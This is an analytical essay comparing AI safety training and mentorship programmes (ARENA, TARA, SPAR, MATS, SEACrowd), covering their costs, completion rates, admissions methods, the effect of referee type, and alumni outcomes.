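People in the field disagree about what ARENA adds. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, by a former participant and teaching assistant who went on to manage research at MATS, argues that the programme works mainly as a signal, because it selects promising people and later programmes trust its selection. The proposal considers the exercises less important because they have one right answer and come with tests, while researchers have to decide what to try and whether to believe their results. It suggests replacing the teaching with four one-week research projects.

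The evidence for the signalling view is thin. Its author points to at least four people who took ARBOx, a two-week version of ARENA in Oxford, and then won places on elite fellowships. They might have won those places without the course, or because it taught them a lot. One of ARBOx's organisers replied that participants rated the course 9.15 out of 10 on average for developing their technical skills, much higher than they rated anything to do with signalling. But participants may not know why a fellowship accepted them, and most would probably rather believe it was for their skills than for the course's name on their CV.

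James Hindmarch, who leads ARENA's programme, gave a more useful answer. ARENA has looked at what happened to people it didn't select, and found that attending has an effect for applicants near the borderline. It hasn't published the analysis, and he concedes that signalling could explain the effect, since attendees gain a credential as well as skills. Even so, almost every alignment programme lacks this kind of comparison, and ARENA could help the whole field by releasing it.

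This disagreement matters a great deal for people studying alone. A former participant who later completed MATS said the most valuable things about ARENA were confidence, the validation of getting in, friendships, and contact with researchers at the office. None of these comes with the free notebooks. The participant also thought that most of the valuable technical content would fit into a week and that practice on the exercises hadn't made them much better at research. If this experience is typical, someone who completes every exercise at home misses most of the benefit despite doing most of the work.

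One idea in the proposal would help such a person by making ARENA's material an entry requirement and testing applicants on it automatically, so that they could prove they knew it however they had learned it. Commenters pointed out that someone who gave one day a fortnight to the notebooks would need most of a year just to qualify, and that the programme would lose talented programmers who didn't have that time. Hindmarch added that people generally struggle to get through the material alone, which is presumably why they apply.

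### Saturdays in Sydney and Melbourne

TARA first ran from 1 March to 31 May 2025. Participants met in their own city every Saturday for 14 weeks, from 9:30 am to 5 pm. Each session began with an hour's lecture, and participants worked in pairs for the rest of the day. A single teaching assistant, Dan Wilhelm, supported both cities remotely. Participants studied for an average of 3 hours 25 minutes a week outside the sessions, so they spent about 11 hours a week on the course, including breaks. Before the course began, Kyriacos had told funders in *Help launch the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA)* to expect 10 to 15 hours.

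One Saturday covered roughly one day of ARENA. At that pace the whole curriculum would have taken 25 weeks, so the organisers left out reinforcement learning:

| Weeks | Topic |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Foundations of machine learning |
| 4–8 | Transformers and interpretability |
| 9–11 | Evaluations |
| 12–14 | A project of the participant's own |

The organisers changed the pairs every week so people would meet more of the group and see different ways of working. The drawback was that some partners weren't fully engaged, and some participants felt held back by a gap in skill. ARENA deals with the same problem by asking participants each day how their pairing went and using software to match people who work well together. This is easier with 26 people in one room than with two groups of about ten.

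Each participant paid a bond of 150 Australian dollars (AUD). Those who came to at least 10 of the 14 Saturdays and presented a project got AUD 165 back. TARA admitted 21 of its 46 applicants, without interviews, and 19 completed the course. If the other two forfeited their bonds, that AUD 300 covered the extra AUD 15 for everyone else, so the scheme cost TARA nothing. It's impossible to say how much the bond helped, because it attracted people who were already willing to bind themselves, as the commitment device in the Stanford statistics course did, and because participants also had partners waiting for them.

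TARA's 90% completion rate is far higher than that of any of the large free courses, even though its selection was much less strict than ARENA's. But participants could complete TARA without finishing a single notebook, and could miss four Saturdays, so the rate reflects attendance more than mastery of the material. In weekly surveys, participants were mostly moderately or very confident that they could explain the previous week's ideas to a newcomer. They were least confident about the eighth week, which covered a model trained on moves in the board game Othello.

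### The cost of an extra completer

TARA spent AUD 18,880, or AUD 899 for each of its 21 participants, some of whom would have learned the material anyway. TARA asked the 19 who completed the course how likely they would have been to finish the ARENA curriculum on their own. Their average answer was 41.8%, and nine said 30% or less.

If that average applies to all 21 people who started, about 8.8 of them would have finished alone. TARA had 19 completers, so it added about 10.2:

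cost per extra completer = total cost ÷ (completers with TARA − completers without it)

= 18,880 ÷ (19 − 0.418 × 21) ≈ AUD 1,850

The table shows how the result changes if the participants misjudged their chances.

| Real chance of finishing alone | Would have finished alone | Extra completers | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 | 17.9 | AUD 1,050 |
| 20% | 4.2 | 14.8 | AUD 1,280 |
| 41.8% | 8.8 | 10.2 | AUD 1,850 |
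| 60% | 12.6 | 6.4 | AUD 2,950 |
| 75% | 15.8 | 3.2 | AUD 5,810 |

The cost can't fall much below AUD 1,000, even if no participant would have managed alone, but it rises quickly if most would have. That seems unlikely, because few of the committed students in Harvard's and MIT's courses finished, and applicants who narrowly missed admission to Georgia Tech did little studying on their own. People tend to overestimate how well they will stick to a plan, so the 41.8% estimate is probably too high.

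The figure may also be too low. People who gave up 14 Saturdays may want to believe that doing so was necessary. The question also asked about the whole ARENA curriculum, while TARA's participants only had to attend most sessions of a shorter course and present a project. More of them might have managed that alone. I would give more weight to the record of self-paced courses than to either of these reasons, but a survey of 19 people can't settle the matter.

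The larger uncertainty is in the AUD 18,880 budget, because the venues were free and the organisers were volunteers or paid from other grants. TARA notes that the course would otherwise have cost much more. If the unpaid work was worth as much as the whole budget, each extra completer cost AUD 3,700. TARA still estimates that its format costs between a fifth and a fifteenth as much as a residential fellowship. Most of the expenses were fixed, and adding one more participant cost only AUD 382, so a larger course would cost less per person until it needed another teacher.

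All of this prices people who finish a course, and only some of them will do research.

### After the course

Soon after the 2025 course ended, one participant had an offer from a research programme and three had part-time AI safety jobs as a direct result of their projects. Six months later, TARA reported that 29% had won further competitive fellowships and 29% had moved into AI safety roles, but didn't say whether the two groups overlapped. Two of the projects had led to published research.

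The latest figure comes from *Zac Broeren's quick takes*. Broeren, who took the 2025 course and now manages the programme, reports that nine of the 15 graduates TARA tracked (60%) had a fellowship or an AI safety role within a year. This leaves out four graduates, so the share among all 19 is between 47%, if none of the four found a position, and 68%, if all of them did. These positions are also not all research jobs, since a fellowship is further training and an AI safety role can be something else, such as Broeren's own job.

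Even 47% would be impressive for a part-time course that admitted nearly half its applicants, if the course caused it. But some participants already had academic posts in machine learning, and one student with the time and interest to apply to TARA might well have applied to fellowships too. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether the course's effect was large or small.

TARA's expansion may have created such a group by accident. For its first round of 2026, TARA advertised places in seven cities: Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane, Singapore, Manila, Tokyo and Taipei. It planned to run only where there was enough demand. By late February it had accepted about 75 people in six cities, according to *Yanni Kyriacos's quick takes*, and Taipei wasn't among them. People who applied in Taipei were willing to give up their Saturdays but apparently had no group to join. TARA could ask them what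 they are doing now. There may be only a few of them, and they would differ in some ways from people in the other cities, but TARA didn't reject them for being weaker candidates.

For the second round, TARA was considering twelve cities, adding Hong Kong, Auckland, Bangalore, Delhi and Hyderabad to the original seven. It hopes eventually to train more than 1,000 people a year. Each teacher handles about 26 participants in two cities, so reaching that goal with two rounds a year would require about 20 teachers. Finding that many seems achievable, since ARENA alone teaches about 80 people a year and TARA asks teachers to have completed most of the ARENA curriculum. In 2026 TARA offered teachers AUD 80 an hour for about 13 hours a week, which over 14 weeks comes to AUD 560 per participant.

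Finding participants may be harder than finding teachers. TARA was still advertising nine places a week before its first round of 2026 was due to start, and more than a month after the original deadline. ARENA turned away more than 500 people that spring. A programme that meets in person needs a group of qualified applicants in every city, and a shortage of places in London evidently doesn't mean there are enough applicants in Brisbane.

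### Who can use each format

| | Alone | TARA (2025) | ARENA 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Any; about 290 hours by participants' estimates | 14 Saturdays and about 3.5 hours a week | Five weeks full-time |
| Help | Written solutions and an online chat group | A new partner each week and a remote teacher | A partner and several teachers in the room |
| Admitted | Anyone | 21 of 46 | 30 or 35 of 571 |
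| Finished | Unknown | 19 of 21 | 26 of 27 |

Many people with jobs can't attend ARENA, and some realise this only after being accepted. Over the last four rounds, 26 of the 133 people selected didn't take up their place, often because of personal circumstances, though a few joined a later round. Many others must have seen the dates and never applied. Participants get about six weeks' notice, which isn't long to arrange leave, childcare and perhaps a visa.

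TARA removes most of these obstacles. Nobody has to cross a border or resign, and 45% of the first group were full-time professionals. But giving up every Saturday for 14 weeks is hard for a single parent, and impossible for a nurse who works weekends or someone who keeps the Sabbath. Either of those two might be able to save up five weeks' leave and go to London instead.

Where people live can also rule out either programme. TARA requires attendance in person and admits only people who live in one of its cities. ARENA takes people from anywhere who can travel, and its sixth round included participants from Kenya, Argentina and the Philippines. A programmer in Nairobi therefore has a small chance of getting into ARENA but no chance of getting into TARA. A programmer in Manila with two children and an ordinary salary might be able to attend TARA but not ARENA.

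Both programmes are for people who already program well, and ARENA also looks for a record of interest in AI safety, so neither suits a beginner. Someone who has only just heard of alignment can start the free exercises immediately but will probably have to do them alone.

Learners can also find company more cheaply. *ARENA in 12 weeks* divides the exercises among standing groups of two or three people, who meet without a teacher for three or four hours a week. It assumes no background in machine learning, marks the essential parts of each notebook, and tells learners they can always read the solution when they're stuck. People can look for study partners in ARENA's chat group, which had more than 300 members by 2023. A group of three stops working as soon as two people lose interest, and there seem to be no figures on how many groups finish.

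Still, a small online group may be the only format that works for some of the people an open curriculum is meant to reach. Even TARA's new group in Tokyo would be much too far for the learner in southern Japan to travel to every Saturday.

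## SPAR, MATS and SEACrowd: research under a mentor

ARENA's exercises give learners the questions. To do research, learners need an unanswered question worth months of work. John Teichman, who interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in late 2025, describes the ability to find such questions as perhaps the most essential skill in the field and the most elusive.

A mentor can make up for this in ways a curriculum can't, at first by supplying the question. Once the work is under way, the mentor sees results every week and can point out a mistake before the newcomer spends another month building on it. The mentor often becomes a co-author and can later tell an employer what the newcomer is like to work with.

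The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) offers remote, part-time mentoring to anyone from undergraduates to mid-career professionals. MATS is a selective full-time fellowship. SEACrowd, a community that researches AI for Southeast Asian languages, runs an apprenticeship for people starting a research career. The apprenticeship's projects are about language models, not alignment, but it also tries to provide mentors, for people far from the main research centres.

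### From application to publication

A mentor proposes each SPAR project, decides what to ask applicants, and chooses as many of them as they like, or none. The mentor then supervises the team for 2 to 10 hours a week, while each mentee works 5 to 20 hours. SPAR requires regular written reports, and projects can apply for up to $30,000 for computing and other costs. After three months, the teams present their work at an online "Demo Day", and many continue until they have a paper. According to SPAR, most projects lead to a published paper or a preprint with mentees as co-authors.

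At MATS, how fellows get a research question depends on the mentor. MATS's *Autumn 2026* lists some mentors who assign a direction and others who let fellows choose from a few projects. Anthropic's mentors pitch projects at the start, and fellows spend about a week trying them out before stating their preferences. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and can send questions in between. Some mentors offer only high-level advice, and one tells applicants not to expect help with debugging. MATS also employs research managers, who meet most fellows weekly and help them when they get stuck.

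Fellows traditionally submit a research plan halfway through and present their results at a symposium at the end. Ten or twelve weeks is short for a research project, so those who want to continue can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding, which about 80% of recent applicants received.

One SEACrowd team tried to stop chatbots from drifting into English when people use them in less common languages. The team studied how a model represents different languages internally, then found a way to push it towards the intended language as it writes, without retraining it. The method resembles the steering vector in Nanda's exercise for beginners, but the apprentices had experienced researchers to help them turn the idea into a paper. Four apprentices and five mentors wrote the paper, with the apprentices' names first, and a workshop at a major language-research conference accepted it.

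### Who can take part

The table gives the most recent figures for each programme.

| | SPAR | MATS | SEACrowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 | 2026 |
| Format | Remote, part-time | Mostly in person in Berkeley or London, full-time | Remote |
| Length | Three months | 12 weeks | Four months of research |
| Size | More than 130 projects | 120 fellows | Five projects |
| Mentors | 2–10 hours a week each | 100 | 12, with two or three to a team |
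| Applicants accepted | 13–33% (autumn 2025) | About 5% | – |
| Pay | None | $15,000, housing, meals and travel | – |

SPAR is the easier of the two alignment programmes to combine with a job or a family. It doesn't require research experience, and SPAR says many successful mentees had none. It would have suited the learner in southern Japan. But mentors usually look for a technical or policy background, and anyone who needs those 5 to 20 hours for paid work can't take part.

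An applicant's chance of getting into SPAR depends partly on how many projects they apply to. SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports that in autumn 2025 mentors accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects, 20% of those who applied to three to five, and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. People who apply to more projects are probably keener, which would explain some of the difference, but each application is also another chance. Projects received between five and 249 applications. SPAR's website now marks the projects with fewer applications, which helps applicants who have no friends in the field to advise them.

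Applying also takes time. The blogger yeedrag (2025) applied to seven programmes and, in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, recorded spending nine hours on SPAR, 22 on MATS and about 60 in total. SPAR at first rejected yeedrag for every project, and reversed this only after two mentors asked what had happened. We can't tell from one applicant's log how common such mistakes are. But 60 hours is six weeks of study for someone with ten free hours a week, and an applicant will usually be rejected by most of the programmes.

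MATS removes much of the financial barrier for the people it admits. It says fellows in summer 2027 will get $19,200 and free housing. It is less accommodating to people with other responsibilities. It sometimes lets exceptionally strong candidates work 20 hours a week, but not if they need a visa to come to Berkeley, and it offers no visa support for London. A parent in India who can work only half-time would therefore have to persuade a mentor to supervise them remotely.

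Only MATS seems to publish figures on gender. It has brought in more women since its seventh round, but their share of those who passed the mentors' bar hasn't grown. In that round, women were 24% of applicants who gave their gender. Fourteen women passed, making up 30% of everyone who did, a slightly higher share than in the tenth round. In the tenth round, MATS introduced central review in which reviewers couldn't see some personal details. This made no clear difference to how often women passed compared with men. In the three previous rounds, women had passed slightly more often than men in two and slightly less often in one.

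### What went wrong at SEACrowd

SEACrowd's first round, in 2024 and 2025, had 12 apprentices in three teams. They produced two workshop papers and a collection of conversations in eight Southeast Asian languages, described in a preprint. The conversations reflect local customs, such as forms of politeness, that researchers elsewhere would be less likely to think of. Samuel Cahyawijaya, a lead mentor who helped start SEACrowd, considers the round a success but is frank about its problems.

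Apprentices had jobs, courses and family events, and even the motivated ones struggled to keep up a project for several months. Skills varied widely within teams. When one or two people did most of the technical work, they burned out, while others felt they were holding the team back and lost interest. Mentors were volunteers in different time zones who sometimes became too busy to help, and teams with several mentors didn't always get consistent advice. Each project was supposed to last until its paper was ready, and without an end date, motivation fell, especially after early experiments failed.

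For 2026, SEACrowd made these changes:

- It assesses applicants' coding experience, available time and reasons for applying, and tells them more clearly how much work to expect.
- It forms teams with a shared minimum of skills, appoints a lead apprentice to divide up the work, and designs projects with room for different strengths.
- It gives each mentor a defined role and each team a backup in case one mentor is overloaded.
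- It limits research to four months, with a presentation halfway through and an assessment by people outside the team.

The team lists on SEACrowd's website show the shortage of mentors. The first three teams had four or five mentors each, but only six people filled those 14 places, and three of them were on every team. In 2026, 12 mentors share five teams of two or three mentors each, so most need to follow only one project. One of the new mentors was an apprentice in the first round, so former apprentices can become mentors within a year or two, at least in a supporting role.

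The fixed end date also makes sense, since deadlines helped students in other settings. SEACrowd still has no formal eligibility limits and says it values potential more than credentials, but its stricter selection checks for coding experience and free time, which will favour people who already have both. BlueDot and ARENA faced the same trade-off.

### How far mentors can stretch

SPAR offered 46 projects in spring 2025, more than 80 that autumn and more than 130 the following spring. If each project takes 2 to 10 hours of a mentor's time a week, mentors would spend 260 to 1,300 hours a week supervising 130 projects. The roughly 1,100 people in the headcount quoted earlier work about 44,000 hours a week, so SPAR would take up 0.6% to 3% of the field's time. Some of that time also benefits the mentors, who get help with their own research.

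SPAR asks its mentors to have about as much research experience as a late-stage doctoral student or a MATS fellow. Many more people have that much experience than there are senior researchers in the field, and their number grows each time MATS finishes a round.

MATS has also had more willing mentors than it could use. For winter 2024–25, according to MATS, 87 people offered to mentor and asked for 223 fellows in total, but it expected to have room for 80. In summer 2025, 115 people offered and 57 took part, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*. MATS turns some of them down because it doubts the value of their research, and a bad mentor can waste a newcomer's summer. Money is also a limit. At the rates for summer 2027, stipends and computing would cost $43,200 per fellow, or about $5.2 million for 120 fellows, before housing, food and staff. Money and the quality of mentors therefore limit MATS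 at least as much as mentors' willingness does.

Even so, the number of applicants has grown faster than the number of places:

| MATS round | Completed applications | Places | Applications per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | 80 (expected) | 11 |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 98 | 15 |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | 120 (planned) | 18 |

The last increase may partly reflect a change in the application process. By summer 2026, applicants started with a general form and chose mentors only if they reached the final stage. In the round before, yeedrag spent 13 hours answering individual mentors' questions early on, which must have put some people off finishing. It's also unclear how much of the growth is due to free materials, since AI safety became better known over the same period and MATS pays well.

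More applicants don't necessarily mean better fellows. Mentors' average rating of their fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten from the sixth round to the ninth, while applications ranged from 878 to 1,454. Mentors may grade each group against their expectations, which would hide a real improvement. If the ratings are accurate, the extra applications mostly led to more rejections.

The tightest limit may be hiring after the fellowship. Teichman's interviewees said that even when they had the money to hire, they had too few senior people to supervise junior staff, so they wanted people who needed little supervision. In judging candidates, they relied most on having worked with them or on a trusted colleague's recommendation, which fits Nanda's view of references. They also expected to need fewer junior people as AI agents took over routine experiments. Teichman presents these as impressions,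 and MATS has an interest in the conclusion that employers need fellowships. But if the impressions are right, SPAR could double again without many more of its mentees finding jobs.

### How selectors choose

If a selector has 18 applications for each place and can't read them all closely, they can use a degree or a well-known referee as a shortcut. This would most disadvantage people who taught themselves from open materials. MATS has analysed its own admissions in enough detail to test part of this argument.

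In summer 2026 a language model scored the applications for empirical research, and mentors saw mostly people with high scores. The score gives most weight to research:

score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

Relevance is 1 for experience directly related to the projects, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.60 for distant experience. If two applicants both get 3 for each kind of skill, one who has worked on alignment scores 3.0, while a biologist with distant experience scores 2.4, slightly below the average of 2.46 among those who reached the final stage. Relevant experience may well make a fellow more productive in 12 weeks. But the formula puts outsiders, who could make the field more varied, at a disadvantage even when their research skills are just as good.

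In the final stage, mentors ranked the applicants they wanted to work with, and an applicant's chance of being ranked also varied with the type of referee. According to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, 19.6% of applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation were ranked by at least one mentor, compared with 7.2% of the others. For applicants with a referee from an industry other than AI, as a nurse or web developer is likely to have, the figure was 4.4%, compared with 9.2% for those without one.

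These differences don't prove that mentors were impressed by names, because people with a referee in AI safety often have better experience as well. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* looks at the previous round, in which fellows with such a referee received slightly higher ratings (7.65 against 7.31). The type of referee didn't help predict ratings once reviewers' scores were taken into account, though the sample was small. To find out whether competition makes selectors rely more on names, MATS would need to compare rounds with different numbers of applicants, but it has sorted referees by type only since the ninth round.

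Applications don't predict performance well, which gives reviewers more reason to use shortcuts. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that coding scores, education and reviewers' judgements together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three rounds. As with the coding test, these figures cover only people who got in, but among them, fine distinctions between applications seem to be mostly guesswork.

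### Whether tests choose different people

MATS has several tests that could show whether people without impressive CVs can do the work. The coding test is the least convincing, because scores had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. In the summer 2026 round, MATS still sent 14 people to the final stage because of high coding scores, and mentors ranked five of them (36%). MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* compares them with the 14 lowest-scoring people who advanced normally, none of whom mentors ranked. That comparison makes the coding test look better than it should, because the 14 strong coders had an average application score of 2.55, slightly above the average for all finalists. Mentors ranked 19% of all finalists in empirical research, and with only 14 people, the difference between 19% and 36% could be due to chance.

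A test of research judgement looks more promising. It asked 393 finalists to assess an imaginary research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that mentors ranked 47% of those in the top category and 12% of those in the bottom one. In random pairs of one ranked and one unranked applicant, the ranked applicant would have the higher test score about 63% of the time, compared with 62% for the application score and 50% by chance.

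The two scores had a correlation of only 0.03, so they favoured different people. If MATS chose the best 100 of 400 applicants on each of two unrelated scores, only about 25 people would be on both lists. The correlation might be stronger among all applicants, since the people compared here had already done well on the application score. Mentors may also have seen the test results before ranking anyone. If so, the test would predict their rankings partly because it influenced them. MATS doesn't report whether the people who did well on the test had different backgrounds, which is what matters for widening the field.

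Nanda's selection is the clearest sign that a trial of real work lets in people whom an application score would exclude. He first judges applicants on a short research project. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) says that about 32 of them then join a five-week online programme, and some continue to the full fellowship. Of his trainees, 23 also went through the central process. The application score would have rejected 14 of them, but mentors ranked eight of those 14 (57%) and five of the nine who passed (56%). Most of the rankings probably came from Nanda, who had already chosen these people once, so they aren't independent evidence of ability. Still, he had watched the trainees work for weeks, which is better evidence than an application form.

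A five-week trial takes a lot of time from mentors and applicants. MATS now gives all applicants a 20-minute reasoning test that needs no special preparation, which is much fairer to people with little free time, provided it predicts good research. Applicants to the empirical track who advance may have to do another three to five hours of coding.

People who can apply more than once have an advantage under any of these methods. About a quarter of applicants in summer 2026 had applied before. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, mentors ranked 15.2% of them and 6.2% of first-time applicants, so returning applicants made up 46% of everyone ranked. MATS advises people to do SPAR or ARENA first, and SPAR advises them to complete ARENA's curriculum. This sequence is useful for outsiders, who can find at SPAR the kind of referee that helps at MATS. But each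 step takes months, and the free exercises no longer make anyone stand out once most applicants have done them.

### What happens to fellows afterwards

MATS says that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security, but doesn't explain how it counted them. In 2024, 72 alumni of the first four rounds replied to a MATS survey, 46% of those eligible. Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment and 29% were doing alignment research independently. Counting both groups, the share of all eligible alumni working in alignment was about 36% if none of those who didn't reply did such work, and about 90% if all of them did.

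Many MATS fellows would have tried to enter the field without the program. When MATS asked fellows in winter 2023–24 what they might otherwise have done that winter, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% said the same with a mentor. They could give several answers, so between 24% and 37% expected to be doing alignment research anyway. A job at a technology company outside alignment was named by 21%. MATS may have brought some of those people into the field, though a winter in another job doesn't mean they would have stayed there.

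In a 2025 MATS survey, alumni most often said the fellowship had helped them by improving their research or technical skills, with 32 mentions. A stronger CV received 30, professional connections 24 and a reference from the mentor 21, together more than twice as many as skills. Someone who learned just as much alone would still lack these three benefits, and Teichman's interviews suggest that employers care most about the reference.

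None of these surveys has a comparison group, so they can't show how many people stay in research because of a mentor. MATS could use its waiting list as one. In summer 2026 it made about 120 offers and put another 63 people on the list. Two years later, it could check who is still in research and compare the lowest-ranked people who got offers with those at the top of the waiting list. Even with everyone in both groups included, one round could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 percentage points or more, so MATS would have to combine several rounds.

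Some people on the waiting list will find a mentor elsewhere. MATS turned yeedrag down, but two other fellowships, Astra and ERA, offered places, and yeedrag accepted Astra's. A comparison with the waiting list would therefore measure what MATS adds over the other programmes available, which may be much less than what a mentor adds for someone with no other offer. To measure the second effect, SPAR could hold a lottery among applicants its mentors consider equally good, especially those without a referee in the field.
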